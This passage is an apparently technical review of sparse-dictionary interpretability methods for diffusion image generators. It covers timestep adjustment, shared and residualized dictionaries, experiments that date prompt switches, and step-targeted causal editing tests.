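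He and colleagues start from a named concept, such as adding a smile. They freeze the trained dictionary and fit a linear map from its features to that concept, using 1,000 real images per concept. The resulting features have reliable names, but the method, like a probe, only covers concepts that someone chose in advance.

### Learning from one step and reusing the result

Tinaz and colleagues train a separate dictionary for each step, which requires no assumptions about how activations change with noise. However, feature 12 at one step then has no connection with feature 12 at the next, and covering four blocks over 50 steps would take 200 dictionaries.

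Surkov and colleagues trained only on one-step runs of SDXL Turbo, where the input is always pure noise, but applied the features to runs of many steps. A one-step generator has to produce the finished picture in a single pass, so its activations must represent fine detail, while the first step of a 50-step generator needs only enough information for a blurry average. One-step activations may therefore resemble a longer run's later activations more than their noise level suggests.

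Dictionaries trained on one-step generation also worked on multi-step generation. Surkov and colleagues found that the explained variance of their best dictionaries (k = 160) stayed high throughout four-step runs of SDXL Turbo and 20-step runs of SDXL, with no further training. This is a favourable case because SDXL Turbo is distilled from SDXL, but other pairs of models gave similar results. Xu and colleagues trained dictionaries on SANA-Sprint, a one-step transformer, and reused them on its multi-step teacher, SANA. Surkov and colleagues also trained a dictionary on one-step FLUX.1 schnell and used its features to alter 25-step images from FLUX.1-dev.

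High explained variance shows that the old directions can still reconstruct the new activations, but the same features may not be active at each step. Surkov and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the feature strengths at each step and the step before it, and found it high for most of the run. Neighbouring steps have nearly the same input, so this comparison can miss a slow drift. A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, and eight such turns in the same direction would reduce the similarity to about zero. Comparing every step with the first would be a stricter test.

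Shabalin and colleagues added FLUX features during only the first five of seven steps, because adding them at every step left visible artefacts. The features were also sensitive to context. An anime-style feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but did nothing for "A person". They suggest that a feature in this layer works only when earlier layers have produced something related to it. Like Surkov and colleagues, they trained only on pure noise and list other noise levels as future work.

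### An editing test for the one-step features

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark, RIEBench, to find out whether their features change pictures in the expected way. Each test uses two runs that start from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as a bunny in one and a pig in the other. A segmentation model marks the animal in each picture. Every feature then gets a score based on its average strength s inside the marked areas:

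s(pig) / total(pig) − s(bunny) / total(bunny)

where the totals add up the strengths of all features. The researchers rerun the bunny prompt while adding the features most typical of the pig and subtracting those most typical of the bunny. They measure how much the picture changed with LPIPS, and how well it matches the pig prompt with CLIP. The benchmark has 296 examples in nine categories, all of which passed a check by hand, and the runs use four steps.

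For a given amount of change, the features matched the edit prompt better than individual neurons did in every category except object deletion, where the deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. With the same exception, the features also beat a simpler method that copies the whole update from the marked area. The simpler method was still highly effective, and the features' results became closer to its results as the researchers transferred more features. The dictionary's advantage is that it helps choose what to transfer, since it adds no information that the update lacked.

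The benchmark selects features by comparing two finished runs, so it doesn't test the labels. A researcher who wanted a pig in the image and had only the labels might choose quite different features.

In RIEBench, most of the features selected for colour, material, background and style edits came from the block up.0.1, and most of those for other edits came from up.0.0. Few came from down.2.1, which is puzzling, since disabling that block alters the whole composition. This may be because the paired prompts and shared noise gave both pictures similar compositions, leaving little for down.2.1 to change.

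Surkov and colleagues suggest, based on these results and many examples, that down.2.1 sets the composition, up.0.0 adds local detail, and up.0.1 fills in colour and texture. This resembles the coarse-to-fine order across denoising steps, but it occurs across the layers of a single pass. If they are right, a coarse feature doesn't necessarily belong to an early step, because a one-step generator goes through the whole sequence inside the network.

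### Pooling the steps and adjusting for noise

The simplest dictionary for a full run is trained on activations pooled from every step, without step labels. SAeUron, a system for removing concepts, does this for one block. This approach assumes that the same directions are useful at all noise levels and that one encoder can detect them at every level. Differences in activation scale make that assumption less plausible. In FLUX.1 schnell, Shabalin and colleagues found that the magnitude of the residual stream rises about tenfold across timesteps. With the same relative error, the largest activations would then contribute about a hundred times as much to a squared-error loss as the smallest, so the dictionary would mostly learn to reconstruct activations from the steps where they are largest.

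Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, adjust the activation for the timestep before encoding it:

x′ = x × (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

A small network computes one scale and one shift per channel from the timestep t. It is initialized with the weights that the generator uses to adjust its activations for the noise level. The encoder then takes the scaled and shifted activations x′ as input, and the decoder uses the same directions at every step.

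He and colleagues use a simpler adjustment, adding a learned vector e(t) to the activation. Because the encoder is linear up to the point where it selects the active features, adding a vector only raises or lowers each feature's threshold. Scaling the channels, as TIDE does, changes how much each channel counts, so the same feature can respond to one pattern at high noise and a somewhat different one at low noise while keeping its number and its direction in the decoder.

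Huang and colleagues trained dictionaries for all 28 blocks of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, on 80,000 captioned images. In some runs they used a random sixteenth of the positions in each image. The average results were as follows.

| Dictionary | Error, training images | Error, held-out images | Cosine similarity, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, all positions | 0.0033 | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
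| Plain, sampled positions | 0.0025 | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| Adjusted, all positions | 0.0031 | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| Adjusted, sampled positions | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

With sampled positions, the adjustment lowered the held-out error by 19% but hardly changed the cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from getting the size of the activations right. This would fit Yeung and colleagues' finding that activations from much of the run differ mainly in scale. Sampling the positions improved the direction far more than the adjustment did. All four dictionaries had three to five times as much error on held-out images as on training images.

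The final version of *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tests how the pictures change when reconstructions replace the real activations. PixArt-α's FID rose from 7.30 to 7.45 with the adjusted dictionary in its default setting and to 7.93 with a plain one. In block 27 the plain dictionary did better on FID, 7.34 against 7.64, but the adjusted one did better on five of six measures of how well pictures match their prompts. An adjusted dictionary in block 4 raised FID to 10.49. Huang and colleagues conclude that later blocks contain richer meaning and tolerate the replacement better. A simpler explanation is that an error in block 4 passes through 24 more blocks, which can magnify it.

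These dictionaries are also much less sparse than the others. They have 73,728 features and a default sparsity of 5%. That percentage may be the share of features allowed to be active, which would be consistent with the worse results at 3%. If so, about 3,700 features describe each position, too many for a person to inspect an activation by reading through them.

*DifFRACT* applies the same scale-and-shift adjustment to its transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell and gives stronger evidence that the adjustment helps. Without it, the transcoders for the text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

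### What TIDE's features represent

Huang and colleagues report features at three levels: three-dimensional ones such as "near", "far" and "shadow", classes such as "eagle", and parts such as "beak". To find them, they collected 1,000 images that share an element, averaged the activations from the second-to-last block, and looked for the positions most similar to that average. The individual examples are convincing, but the researchers chose the concepts first and then searched for matches, so the results can't show what share of the 73,728 features have a clear meaning or whether the dictionary as a whole forms a hierarchy.

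They also connect the features to the coarse-to-fine order. In the run they illustrate, the activations changed abruptly at the step where outlines appeared. This agrees with the evidence from restarts and frequency bands, but a single run is weak additional evidence.

The training loss complicates any claim about features that persist. In the 2025 version it includes the term

λ |F(t) − F(t+1)|²

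which penalises change from one step to the next. If F stands for the feature strengths, as seems likely, training rewards the dictionary for features that stay steady. A steady feature would then be partly a result of the loss, and a researcher would need to retrain without this term to learn how steady the generator's own representation is.

### One dictionary for four blocks and fifty steps

*SharedSAE* extends the idea to several blocks. Its single dictionary of 10,240 features covers the four blocks that Surkov and colleagues chose, over all 50 steps of SDXL 1.0, with 20 features active at each position. Write x for the update of block j. The method first divides x by cⱼ, the block's typical size per channel, so that blocks with large updates don't dominate. An adapter then brings the blocks' activations into line:

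Aⱼ(x) = x + UⱼVⱼx

where Uⱼ and Vⱼ are small learned matrices that limit the correction to 16 directions. The encoder computes

u = E(Aⱼ(x/cⱼ) − b) + b′ + p(t) + q(j, t)

and keeps the 20 largest positive values as the feature strengths. Here b and b′ are learned offsets, p(t) is an adjustment for the timestep that all four blocks share, and q(j, t) is a correction for one block at one timestep, which a penalty in the loss keeps small. Both only move thresholds. At a given block, then, a SharedSAE feature looks for the same pattern at every step, unlike a TIDE feature, but the adapter lets the pattern differ between blocks. Another term in the loss pulls each block's average feature strengths towards those of mid.0. Training therefore encourages the blocks to use the same features, and finding that they do is weak evidence about the generator.

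Using one list of features for every block and step lets researchers track where and when a concept is active. SharedSAE compares the five strongest features for a concept at each step with the five at the first step. In down.2.1, the average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 over the run, leaving only two or three of the original five features by the end. The other three blocks showed the same downward trend. A comparison of neighbouring steps can miss this drift.

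Activity also moved between blocks. For most concepts, down.2.1 contributed the largest share throughout, but its share generally fell while those of mid.0 and up.0.1 grew. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, SharedSAE shows individual features in down.2.1 that activate early and fade, and others in up.0.1 that take over later. Surkov and colleagues added features during only part of a 25-step SDXL run and found that those from up.0.1 began to take effect later than those from down.2.1. Together, these results suggest that layer order and step order are linked, with the composition block (down.2.1) most active while the layout is forming and the style block (up.0.1) most active afterwards.

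The handover might still only reflect a change in one block's overall activation strength. SharedSAE uses shares because activations shrink or grow over the run, and shares cancel any change that affects all blocks equally, but not a change in one block. If two blocks contribute equally to "horse" and every feature in the first then halves in strength, the first block's share falls from 50% to 33% although nothing specific to horses has changed. Plotting the shares of unrelated features alongside those of the concept would distinguish the two explanations.

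### Does sharing improve the fit?

SharedSAE left 0.400 of the variance unexplained, on average, against 0.492 for separate dictionaries of the kind Surkov and colleagues designed, and used 28.1 million parameters instead of 104.9 million. The two measures of fit aren't directly comparable, because SharedSAE ran its own dictionary over 50 steps and the separate dictionaries in their native setting of one step without guidance. Surkov and colleagues' own measurements, also from one-step runs, differ greatly from SharedSAE's results for the separate dictionaries.

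| Block | SharedSAE | Separate dictionaries, as SharedSAE ran them | Separate dictionaries, Surkov and colleagues (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.403 | 0.557 | 0.212 |
| mid.0 | 0.455 | 0.533 | 0.335 |
| up.0.0 | 0.364 | 0.458 | 0.294 |
| up.0.1 | 0.379 | 0.420 | 0.258 |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.492 | 0.275 |

The baseline leaves almost twice as much variance unexplained as the dictionaries in the last column, even though it has twice as many features, which should help it. Differences in prompts, sparsity or scaling might account for some of this gap. Whatever the cause, 0.492 is a poor estimate of how well separate dictionaries can perform.

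The 50-step setting may also be easier because of how the variance is measured. If the variance covers all steps together, it includes the average shift of the activations from step to step, which a dictionary that receives t can predict without representing anything about the picture. Suppose two dictionaries both leave 0.492 of the variance within each step unexplained, but the second is also measured on shifts between steps, which make up 19% of its total variance and which it predicts fully. The second would leave only about 0.400 of its total variance unexplained. Training separate dictionaries on the same 50-step activations and measuring the unexplained variance within each step would settle the question.

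The choice of features is also less stable in SharedSAE when the starting noise changes. SharedSAE ranks a block's features for a concept by comparing prompts that include the concept with matched prompts that don't, and keeps the top ten. The overlap between two such lists is the number of features on both divided by the number on at least one. With new starting noise, the overlap was 0.525 for SharedSAE and 0.737 for the separate one-step dictionaries, which means about seven and eight and a half shared features out of ten, respectively. With different prompts, the overlap was about the same for both, at 0.811 and 0.803.

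SharedSAE attributes the difference to its use of 50 steps, because small differences in the starting noise can build up over them, and it averages over several seeds to compensate. This is plausible, but the comparison again changes both the number of steps and the dictionary. A more basic check would be to retrain the dictionary from a different initialisation and see whether it learns the same features.

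SharedSAE's adjustment for time seems to contribute little to stability. When SharedSAE chose features from a different window of steps, the overlap was 0.735 with the adjustment and 0.720 without it, a difference of about a tenth of a feature in a list of ten. The block adapter mattered more. Without it, the effective rank of the dictionary, which measures how many independent directions the features span, fell from 433 to 187.

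### One label, several effects

A shared dictionary gives a direction the same number at every step, and it is natural to give it the same label. SharedSAE's own mathematics shows why this can mislead. Let G be the rest of the network after block j, which turns the block's output into a noise estimate. For a small change Δz in the strength of a feature with direction f, the estimate changes by approximately

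cⱼ Δz J f

where J is the Jacobian of G, a matrix that gives the response of each output to a small change in each input. J depends on the noisy image, the prompt and the noise level. The direction f stays fixed, but Jf can be large at one step and nearly zero at the next, or can alter a different part of the picture. The later steps then transform the change further before it reaches the finished image. SharedSAE says explicitly that it provides shared coordinates for features and no fixed effect on the image.

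Labels can also hide a change in what activates a feature. Labelling methods usually show the examples that activate the feature most strongly. If those all come from low noise, where the feature responds to grass, the label will be "grass" even if at high noise the same feature responds to any dark band across the bottom of the frame. Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake one representation for two. When one feature fades and another takes over, the generator may have replaced one representation with another, or a single representation may have rotated slowly until a different dictionary entry fitted it better.

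The name a researcher gives a feature can depend heavily on which examples they look at. In mid.0, feature 6223 in SharedSAE ranks among the top ten features for cats, dogs and horses, follows the animal's body across species and poses, and is ten to a hundred times weaker for other concepts. Someone who tested only horses would have called it a horse feature. Labelling it three times, using its strongest examples at high, middle and low noise in turn, would show whether "four-legged body" fits the whole run or only part of it.

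## Following one feature through the whole trajectory

A dictionary shared across denoising steps gives a feature the same index at every step, but the feature's strength is computed separately each time. These strengths don't show whether content has just appeared or the network has recomputed it from the previous step's image. To follow a feature through generation, a researcher needs to know when it enters the activations and what happens to it afterwards.

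Separate dictionaries for each step can show that something has changed, but they can't be used to follow a feature from one step to the next. Tinaz and colleagues had to match features across steps after training. They gave each feature the average word embedding (a list of numbers representing a word's meaning) of the objects it activates on, then looked for the feature with the most similar embedding at another step. However, two features can activate on the same objects but represent different things, such as a face's drawing style and its position. If the matched feature has a different effect on the picture, the concept's role may have changed or the match may be wrong.

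Another option is to concatenate the activations from every recorded step into one vector and train a single dictionary on these vectors. Each feature then has a direction for every step and one strength for the whole run. However, much of each step's activation repeats the previous step's. *Fewer Denoising Steps or Cheaper Per-Step Inference* (2025) found highly similar feature maps at consecutive steps in every block it measured. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) found that the middle layers of a video generator compute almost the same features across steps, and fine-tuned a version that skips these layers after the first five steps. A dictionary trained on raw trajectories uses much of its capacity on this repeated content, and its features spread over many steps.

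Language models have a similar problem. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that the usual training objective for sparse autoencoders treats the activations at successive words as independent. In the models they studied, earlier words accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. They therefore split each activation into a part predictable from context and a part that is new. Yeung and colleagues apply a related idea to denoising, but with a single set of feature strengths for the whole trajectory.

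### Keeping what the previous step does not predict

Yeung and colleagues recorded the middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six steps, with noise levels of about 13, 5.1, 2.3, 1.2, 0.57 and 0.04. Six steps have five transitions between them. The researchers rescaled each channel at each step to mean zero and variance one. For every transition, at each of the layer's 64 positions, they then fitted a linear predictor and subtracted its prediction from the actual activation:

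rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the rescaled activation at recorded step i, Wᵢ is a fitted matrix and bᵢ is a fitted offset. The remainder rᵢ is whatever the previous step doesn't predict. It contains about a third of the variance, whereas subtracting the previous activation would have left 43%.

The dictionary's input is the first activation followed by the five remainders, 7,680 numbers in total. The researchers rescaled each of these six blocks again so that none would dominate, then trained one sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the whole list. The autoencoder, which they call a residualized temporal SAE, has 3,840 features, of which 50 are active per trajectory on average.

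Each feature in this dictionary is a sequence of remainders, which the researchers convert back into a sequence of activations. If uᵢ is the feature's part in block i and φᵢ is its direction in the activations at step i, then

φ₀ = u₀, and φᵢ = Wᵢφᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ for later steps.

Each step keeps what the predictor carries forward and adds what is new. If a feature enters at the third of five steps with size 1, and 90% of it persists at each later step, the predictor multiplies it by 0.9 at each of those steps.

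| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Remainder | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At step four the remainder is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, because the prediction matches the actual value. The raw feature is active at three steps, but its remainder is nonzero only at step three. Converting the second row back gives the first.

If the feature vanished from one picture at step five, its raw values would be 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0 and its remainders 0, 0, 1, 0, −0.81. The disappearance is a second event, and representing it requires another dictionary feature. So when a feature's trajectory continues smoothly after the feature first appears, much of that continuity comes from the average behaviour the predictor learned and may not hold for every picture.

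The predictors are also linear, so content that depends nonlinearly on the previous step leaves a remainder and looks new, even if the network could have computed it from that step.

Recording only six steps also loses some detail. When Yeung and colleagues replaced each of the 50 activations with a rescaled copy of the last recorded one, the relative squared error was 14%. Recording every fifth step instead of every tenth would reduce this to 5%, but it would nearly double the number of recorded steps and, if the number of features grew in proportion to the input, more than triple the size of the dictionary.

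### A different measure of error

The remainders contain the same information as the raw trajectory, because the first activation, the remainders and the predictors are enough to rebuild every activation exactly. Training on them changes only how much each reconstruction error counts. Let eᵢ be the error in the activation at step i. Leaving aside the rescaling, a dictionary trained on raw trajectories minimises the sum of eᵢ² over all steps. A dictionary trained on remainders minimises the sum of

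(eᵢ − Wᵢeᵢ₋₁)²

where the first step contributes just its own squared error.

If a dictionary leaves out the feature in the example, the raw squared error is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 = 2.47. The raw error would be 3.43 for a feature that enters at step one and 1 for a feature that enters at step five. Training on raw trajectories therefore favours content that enters early, because the loss counts it again at every later step. The squared error in the remainders is 1 in all three cases, because the remainders count each feature only when it enters.

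Some errors are larger when measured in the remainders. If a reconstruction is wrong by 1 at step three and correct everywhere else, the raw error is 1, but the error in the remainders is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, because the mistake also makes the next transition wrong.

Yeung and colleagues also interpret this statistically. The raw measure is appropriate if the steps are independent, an assumption that Lubana and colleagues criticise in language models. The new measure fits a process in which each step is a linear function of the previous one plus Gaussian noise.

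### Do features act at one transition?

To find out when a feature acts, Yeung and colleagues measured how much its trajectory changes at each transition beyond the linear predictions. For 64% of features in the residualized dictionary, at least three-fifths of the squared change occurred at a single transition, compared with 4% of features in a dictionary trained on raw trajectories.

That comparison favours the residualized dictionary, since the researchers used the same predictors to train it. When they measured plain differences between steps instead, the figures were 59% and 37%. The features do seem more concentrated in time, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

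There was also a large difference late in generation, with 21% of the residualized features peaking at one of the last two transitions, compared with 3% of the raw ones. This is expected from the error calculation, and it means that a raw dictionary has few features that could register a late change.

The residualized dictionary explained 0.31 of the variance in the remainders, compared with 0.18 for the raw dictionary. On the raw activations, the raw dictionary did better, explaining 0.58 of the variance compared with 0.47. Each dictionary did better on the target it was trained to reconstruct, so these figures mainly confirm that the training worked. The residualized dictionary is also at a disadvantage on raw activations because it rebuilds them step by step, and errors carry forward. When the researchers supplied the true previous activation at each step, the linear predictors alone explained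 0.67 of the variance. Adding the residualized dictionary's remainders raised this to 0.76, while adding those implied by the raw dictionary raised it to 0.72.

Yeung and colleagues illustrate three features, one each from the early, middle and late stages. The pictures that most activate the early feature all show a woman as the main subject. The middle feature enters between noise levels 5.1 and 2.3 and covers the grass in front of a house. The late feature responds to necklaces on display busts. These examples fit the coarse-to-fine order, but the late one is not typical. Of the eight late features the researchers shortlisted, it was the only one whose top six pictures shared an object. It is therefore unclear what most late features represent. A proper test of the order would compare all the early features with all the late ones.

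### Dating a change of prompt

In ordinary generation, nobody knows when a feature should appear, so Yeung and colleagues created changes at known steps. They took 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench, the editing benchmark by Surkov and colleagues. For each pair, they generated one picture with the first prompt throughout and four more from the same starting noise, each switching to the second prompt at a different step. In these four, the switch first affected the recorded activations at noise levels of 5.1, 2.3, 1.2 and 0.57.

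They then subtracted the feature strengths of the unswitched run from those of the switched run and averaged the differences over the edited object. They trained a linear classifier to identify the switch time from these differences and tested it on prompt pairs not used in training. The classifier was right 45% of the time with the residualized dictionary and 31% with the raw one, compared with 25% for guessing.

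Earlier switches change the activations more, so the size of the change helps predict when the switch happened. For the raw dictionary, a classifier given only this size was right 41% of the time, better than with all the features. Dividing out the size lowered accuracy with the raw dictionary to 27%, close to chance, but raised it to 54% with the residualized one. In the residualized dictionary, the set of features that change evidently indicates when the switch happened. The activations themselves gave 60% after the same correction, so the residualized dictionary loses a little of the timing information.

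The lead depends on the size of the dictionary. It was 19 percentage points with 1,920 features but only 2 with 15,360, and the interval for the 2-point lead includes zero. The 1,160 examples may have been too few for a classifier with so many inputs. When the classifier used only the five most informative features, the lead with the larger dictionary was 7 points.

Yeung and colleagues also tried to read the date without a classifier:

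1. Take the five features whose strengths changed most between the two runs.
2. For each transition, add up how much those features act there, giving more weight to features that changed more.
3. Choose the first transition at which the total reaches half of its maximum.

This gave the right time in 60% of cases with the residualized dictionary and 25% with the raw one, which assigned nearly every switch to the first transition. As a control, the researchers used the second prompt from the beginning, and the method correctly assigned 260 of the 290 residualized results to the first transition. The raw dictionary would pass this control too, because it assigns nearly every switch to that transition, so the control is informative only alongside the main test.

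The 60% figure is the highest of several. The researchers' pre-specified analysis, which used the classifier's five features weighted by their contribution to its prediction, was right 36% of the time. Using plain differences instead of the predictors to measure when features act lowered the 60% to 46%. All of these results are above chance, but the method's accuracy on a new model will probably vary with such choices.

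Correctly dating a change also does little to identify what changed. Yeung and colleagues tested whether five features could be used to identify the type of edit, such as a change of object or colour. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the residualized features scored 0.51 and the full activation difference scored 0.57.

The date also doesn't show when the image was decided. Late switches hardly altered it. The 90th-percentile LPIPS distance in the edited region fell from 0.63 for the earliest switch to only 0.04 for the latest. The method can therefore correctly date an activation change that occurs after the critical window and barely affects the image.

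### Which design dates a change best?

Yeung and colleagues ran the classifier test on two more designs with similar numbers of active features. One used separate dictionaries, each trained on the remainders of one step. The other used a shared dictionary trained on activations pooled from all six steps.

| Design | Dating accuracy, all features | Dating accuracy, five features | Variance explained, remainders | Variance explained, raw activations |
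|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries on remainders | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Residualized trajectories | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Shared dictionary | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Raw trajectories | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Separate dictionaries are best at dating changes because each of their features belongs to one step, so the list of changed features nearly identifies when the change happened. With only five features, they are not clearly better than the residualized dictionary. Separate dictionaries are probably the better choice for a researcher who only wants to know when something changed. The residualized dictionary is less accurate, but it is the better choice when the researcher also wants to follow a particular feature before and after the change. The 0.63 applies only to separate dictionaries trained on remainders, whereas Tinaz and colleagues trained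 theirs on raw activations.

Reconstruction quality can't be used to rank dictionaries for dating a switch. Across all four designs in the table, the better a design explains the raw activations, the less accurately it dates a switch. Ranking the designs by variance explained in the remainders gives the same order as ranking them by dating accuracy with all features. Four designs are too few to establish a rule, but here the dictionary with the best ordinary reconstruction score was the worst at dating.

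In a more extreme case, one of Xu and colleagues' dictionaries explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features.

Dating features more accurately within the denoising process did not improve control over the image. When Yeung and colleagues used the features to steer images towards a new prompt, most differences between designs were within the margin of error.

### The same test on a diffusion transformer

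Yeung and colleagues repeated the experiment on DiT-XL/2. They recorded one block at five steps and switched the ImageNet class label at one of three times, so guessing the time of the switch would be right a third of the time. For comparison, they trained a TIDE-style dictionary, which covers all steps and adjusts its input for the noise level. The two dictionaries had the same number of parameters and explained nearly the same share of the variance in the raw activations, 0.59 for the residualized one and 0.57 for the TIDE-style one.

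The researchers had chosen in advance to compare the dictionaries using five features. In that comparison, the residualized dictionary correctly identified when the switch happened in 62% of cases, and the TIDE-style one did so in 54%. With all features, the figures were 80% and 51%.

However, the size of the change alone did better than either. A classifier given only this number was right 90% of the time for the TIDE-style dictionary and about 85% for the residualized one. With the size removed, the two dictionaries performed equally well on five features, though the residualized one kept its large lead on all features. Its advantage does carry over to a transformer, but a researcher wouldn't need a dictionary for this particular task.

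The classifier had an easier task on DiT, so its higher accuracies there don't show that the method works better on transformers. It had fewer switch times to choose from, and they were further apart. On DiT's schedule they correspond to noise levels of about 14, 3.1 and 0.9, whereas the noise levels at neighbouring switches in Stable Diffusion 1.5 differed by a factor of only about two. The linear predictors also fitted less well in the transformer, explaining 43% of the variance in later activations, compared with 67% in the U-Net. More of each activation therefore counts as new in the transformer, either because more really is new or because the changes are less linear.

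For each generator, the evidence comes from a single layer, one sampling schedule and one training run per design.

### Other ways to use the order of the steps

*SharedSAE*, published a few months later, tracks the strength of a fixed direction at each of 50 steps, so it can show a feature fading in a particular picture. A residualized feature can't show this because it has a single strength for the whole run. But *SharedSAE* still can't distinguish new content from recomputed content, so it would make sense to use a residualized dictionary to find when a feature enters and a shared one to see how long it lasts.

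Koopman methods extend linear prediction by looking for a set of quantities, often more numerous than the original ones, in which a complicated process becomes linear. Each component then grows or shrinks by its own fixed factor, like the 0.9 in the earlier example, so a researcher can follow it from start to finish. *Hierarchical Koopman Diffusion* (2025) builds a generator this way, with separate linear dynamics for each position in the image. *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025) adds the components back one at a time, in order of these factors, which rebuilds the image from coarse to fine. These components belong to a new linear model, so to explain an existing generator with them, a researcher would have to show that the generator's own activations contain them.

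In *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence*, Choi (2026) tested whether the order of the steps is useful in itself. Choi added noise to photographs at 31 levels, recorded activations from FLUX.1-dev, and trained a sequence model to summarise each image patch's trajectory. On the point-matching benchmark SPair-71k, the model placed 80.5% of points correctly with the steps in order. Accuracy fell to 76.2% when Choi shuffled the steps in the same way for every picture, and to 74.1% with a different shuffle for each picture. A learned weighted average of the steps, which ignores order, scored 75.1%.

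Choi concludes that the chronological order of the steps carries meaning. The drop to 76.2% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because shuffling the steps in the same way for every picture removes no information. The drop shows that this kind of sequence model learns more easily from steps in their natural order, perhaps because neighbouring activations are then similar. The model also condenses each trajectory into one summary without separating it into features, so it can't be used to identify which content entered at which step.

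## Testing features by changing them at chosen steps

A feature can appear in the activations at a particular step without affecting the image. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the feature during some of the denoising steps and compare the result with the unchanged image. Image-editing researchers made such changes before sparse dictionaries for diffusion models became common, and their work first showed how much the timing matters.

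### Bottleneck directions and swapped attention

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited pictures by adding directions to the U-Net's bottleneck, its narrow middle. They used unprompted pixel-space models of faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms. For each attribute, such as smiling, they trained a small network to change the bottleneck at each step. Training rewarded changes that moved the provisional clean picture from "face" towards "smiling face", as measured by CLIP, and penalised other differences. Training used 1,000 pictures and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

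One such direction had the same effect on different faces. Scaling it changed how much they smiled, and multiplying it by a negative number removed the smile, although training had never used negative multiples. Eighty people compared the results with those of DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole generator. They preferred the bottleneck edits 95% of the time for ordinary face attributes and 63% of the time for looks absent from the training photographs, such as a Pixar character.

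Kwon and colleagues edited only the early part of each run, because earlier work had found that high-level content forms first. They stopped editing once the provisional picture came within an LPIPS distance of 0.33 of the finished one, and continued longer when the attribute required a larger change. This rule depends on how close the picture is to its final form, so it is easier to apply to another model than a fixed step number. However, they chose the threshold because it gave good pictures, so it isn't evidence that later edits would have failed.

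They also changed the sampler. In the DDIM update, xᵤ = aᵤD + sᵤN, both the clean estimate D and the noise estimate N come from the network. Write σₜ = sₜ/aₜ for the noise level. If an edit shifts N by δ, then D shifts by −σₜδ, and the next noisy image shifts by

aᵤ(σᵤ − σₜ)δ

which is small because neighbouring steps have similar noise levels. Kwon and colleagues therefore let the edit change D but kept the original N. The shift is then −aᵤσₜδ, which is larger by a factor of σₜ/(σₜ − σᵤ). If a step lowers the noise level by 2%, the factor is 50.

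They call the shift under the ordinary update negligible, but that is true only of a single step, and small shifts can add up over a run. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that bottleneck edits also work with the ordinary update and that the altered update amplifies them. Feature tests should use the ordinary update, because normal image generation never uses the altered one.

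In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) changed the cross-attention maps of Imagen, Google's text-to-image generator. They ran two prompts, such as "lemon cake" and "pumpkin cake", in parallel from the same starting noise and replaced the second run's maps with those of the first. The maps determine where each word acts, while the content still comes from the new prompt, so the result was a pumpkin cake with the lemon cake's layout. Without the swap, changing one word usually produced an unrelated composition.

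Hertz and colleagues then varied the share of steps that used the swapped maps, from none to all. Swapping for more steps preserved more of the original picture, sometimes too much. When they replaced "bicycle" with "car" in the prompt and swapped the maps at every step, they still got a bicycle. Stopping partway kept the composition but let the shape change in the later steps. The evidence is a set of example pictures, and every swap began at the first step, so it doesn't show what swapping only in the late steps would do. The method also can't move an object within the picture.

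### What editors do now

Much image editing no longer requires changing a model's activations. FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, transformers with 12 and 20 billion parameters, edit a picture from a written instruction (*Token Pruning for In-Context Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, 2026). Researchers still adjust the internals of such models for finer control. *Dual-Channel Attention Guidance for Training-Free Image Editing Control in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) adjusts the attention layers to control the trade-off between the strength of an edit and preservation of the rest of the picture. *Disentangling Instruction Influence in Diffusion Transformers for Parallel Multi-Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025) identifies at one preset step which region each instruction concerns, and *FreeFlux* (2025) uses the different roles of a transformer's layers.

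Other methods add directions to the activations of an unmodified generator, and their timing depends on the goal. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) amplifies unusually large activations in a video generator. This improved the videos at every cut-off tested, and the paper concludes that it helps most in the early steps, when global structure forms. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026) concentrates its changes in the late steps and lets the user choose between preserving content and applying a style. *SHIFT* computes a separate direction for each block and step from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still edits the bottleneck and keeps Kwon and colleagues' early interval.

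These schedules fit the coarse-to-fine order, but their designers tuned them to produce good pictures. A test of a feature must allow for a result that would count against the claim about what the feature does.

### Turning an edit into a test

A causal test of one feature has these steps:

1. Choose the feature using one set of pictures, and write down the change it should cause in another set.
2. Choose the layer, the positions in the image and the range of noise levels.
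3. Choose several strengths, each as a fraction of the activation's usual size at that layer and step.
4. Generate each picture with and without the change, keeping the prompt, guidance, starting noise and any noise added during sampling the same.
5. Repeat with a random direction of equal size, at the same positions and steps.
6. Measure the intended change and the damage to the rest of the picture separately.

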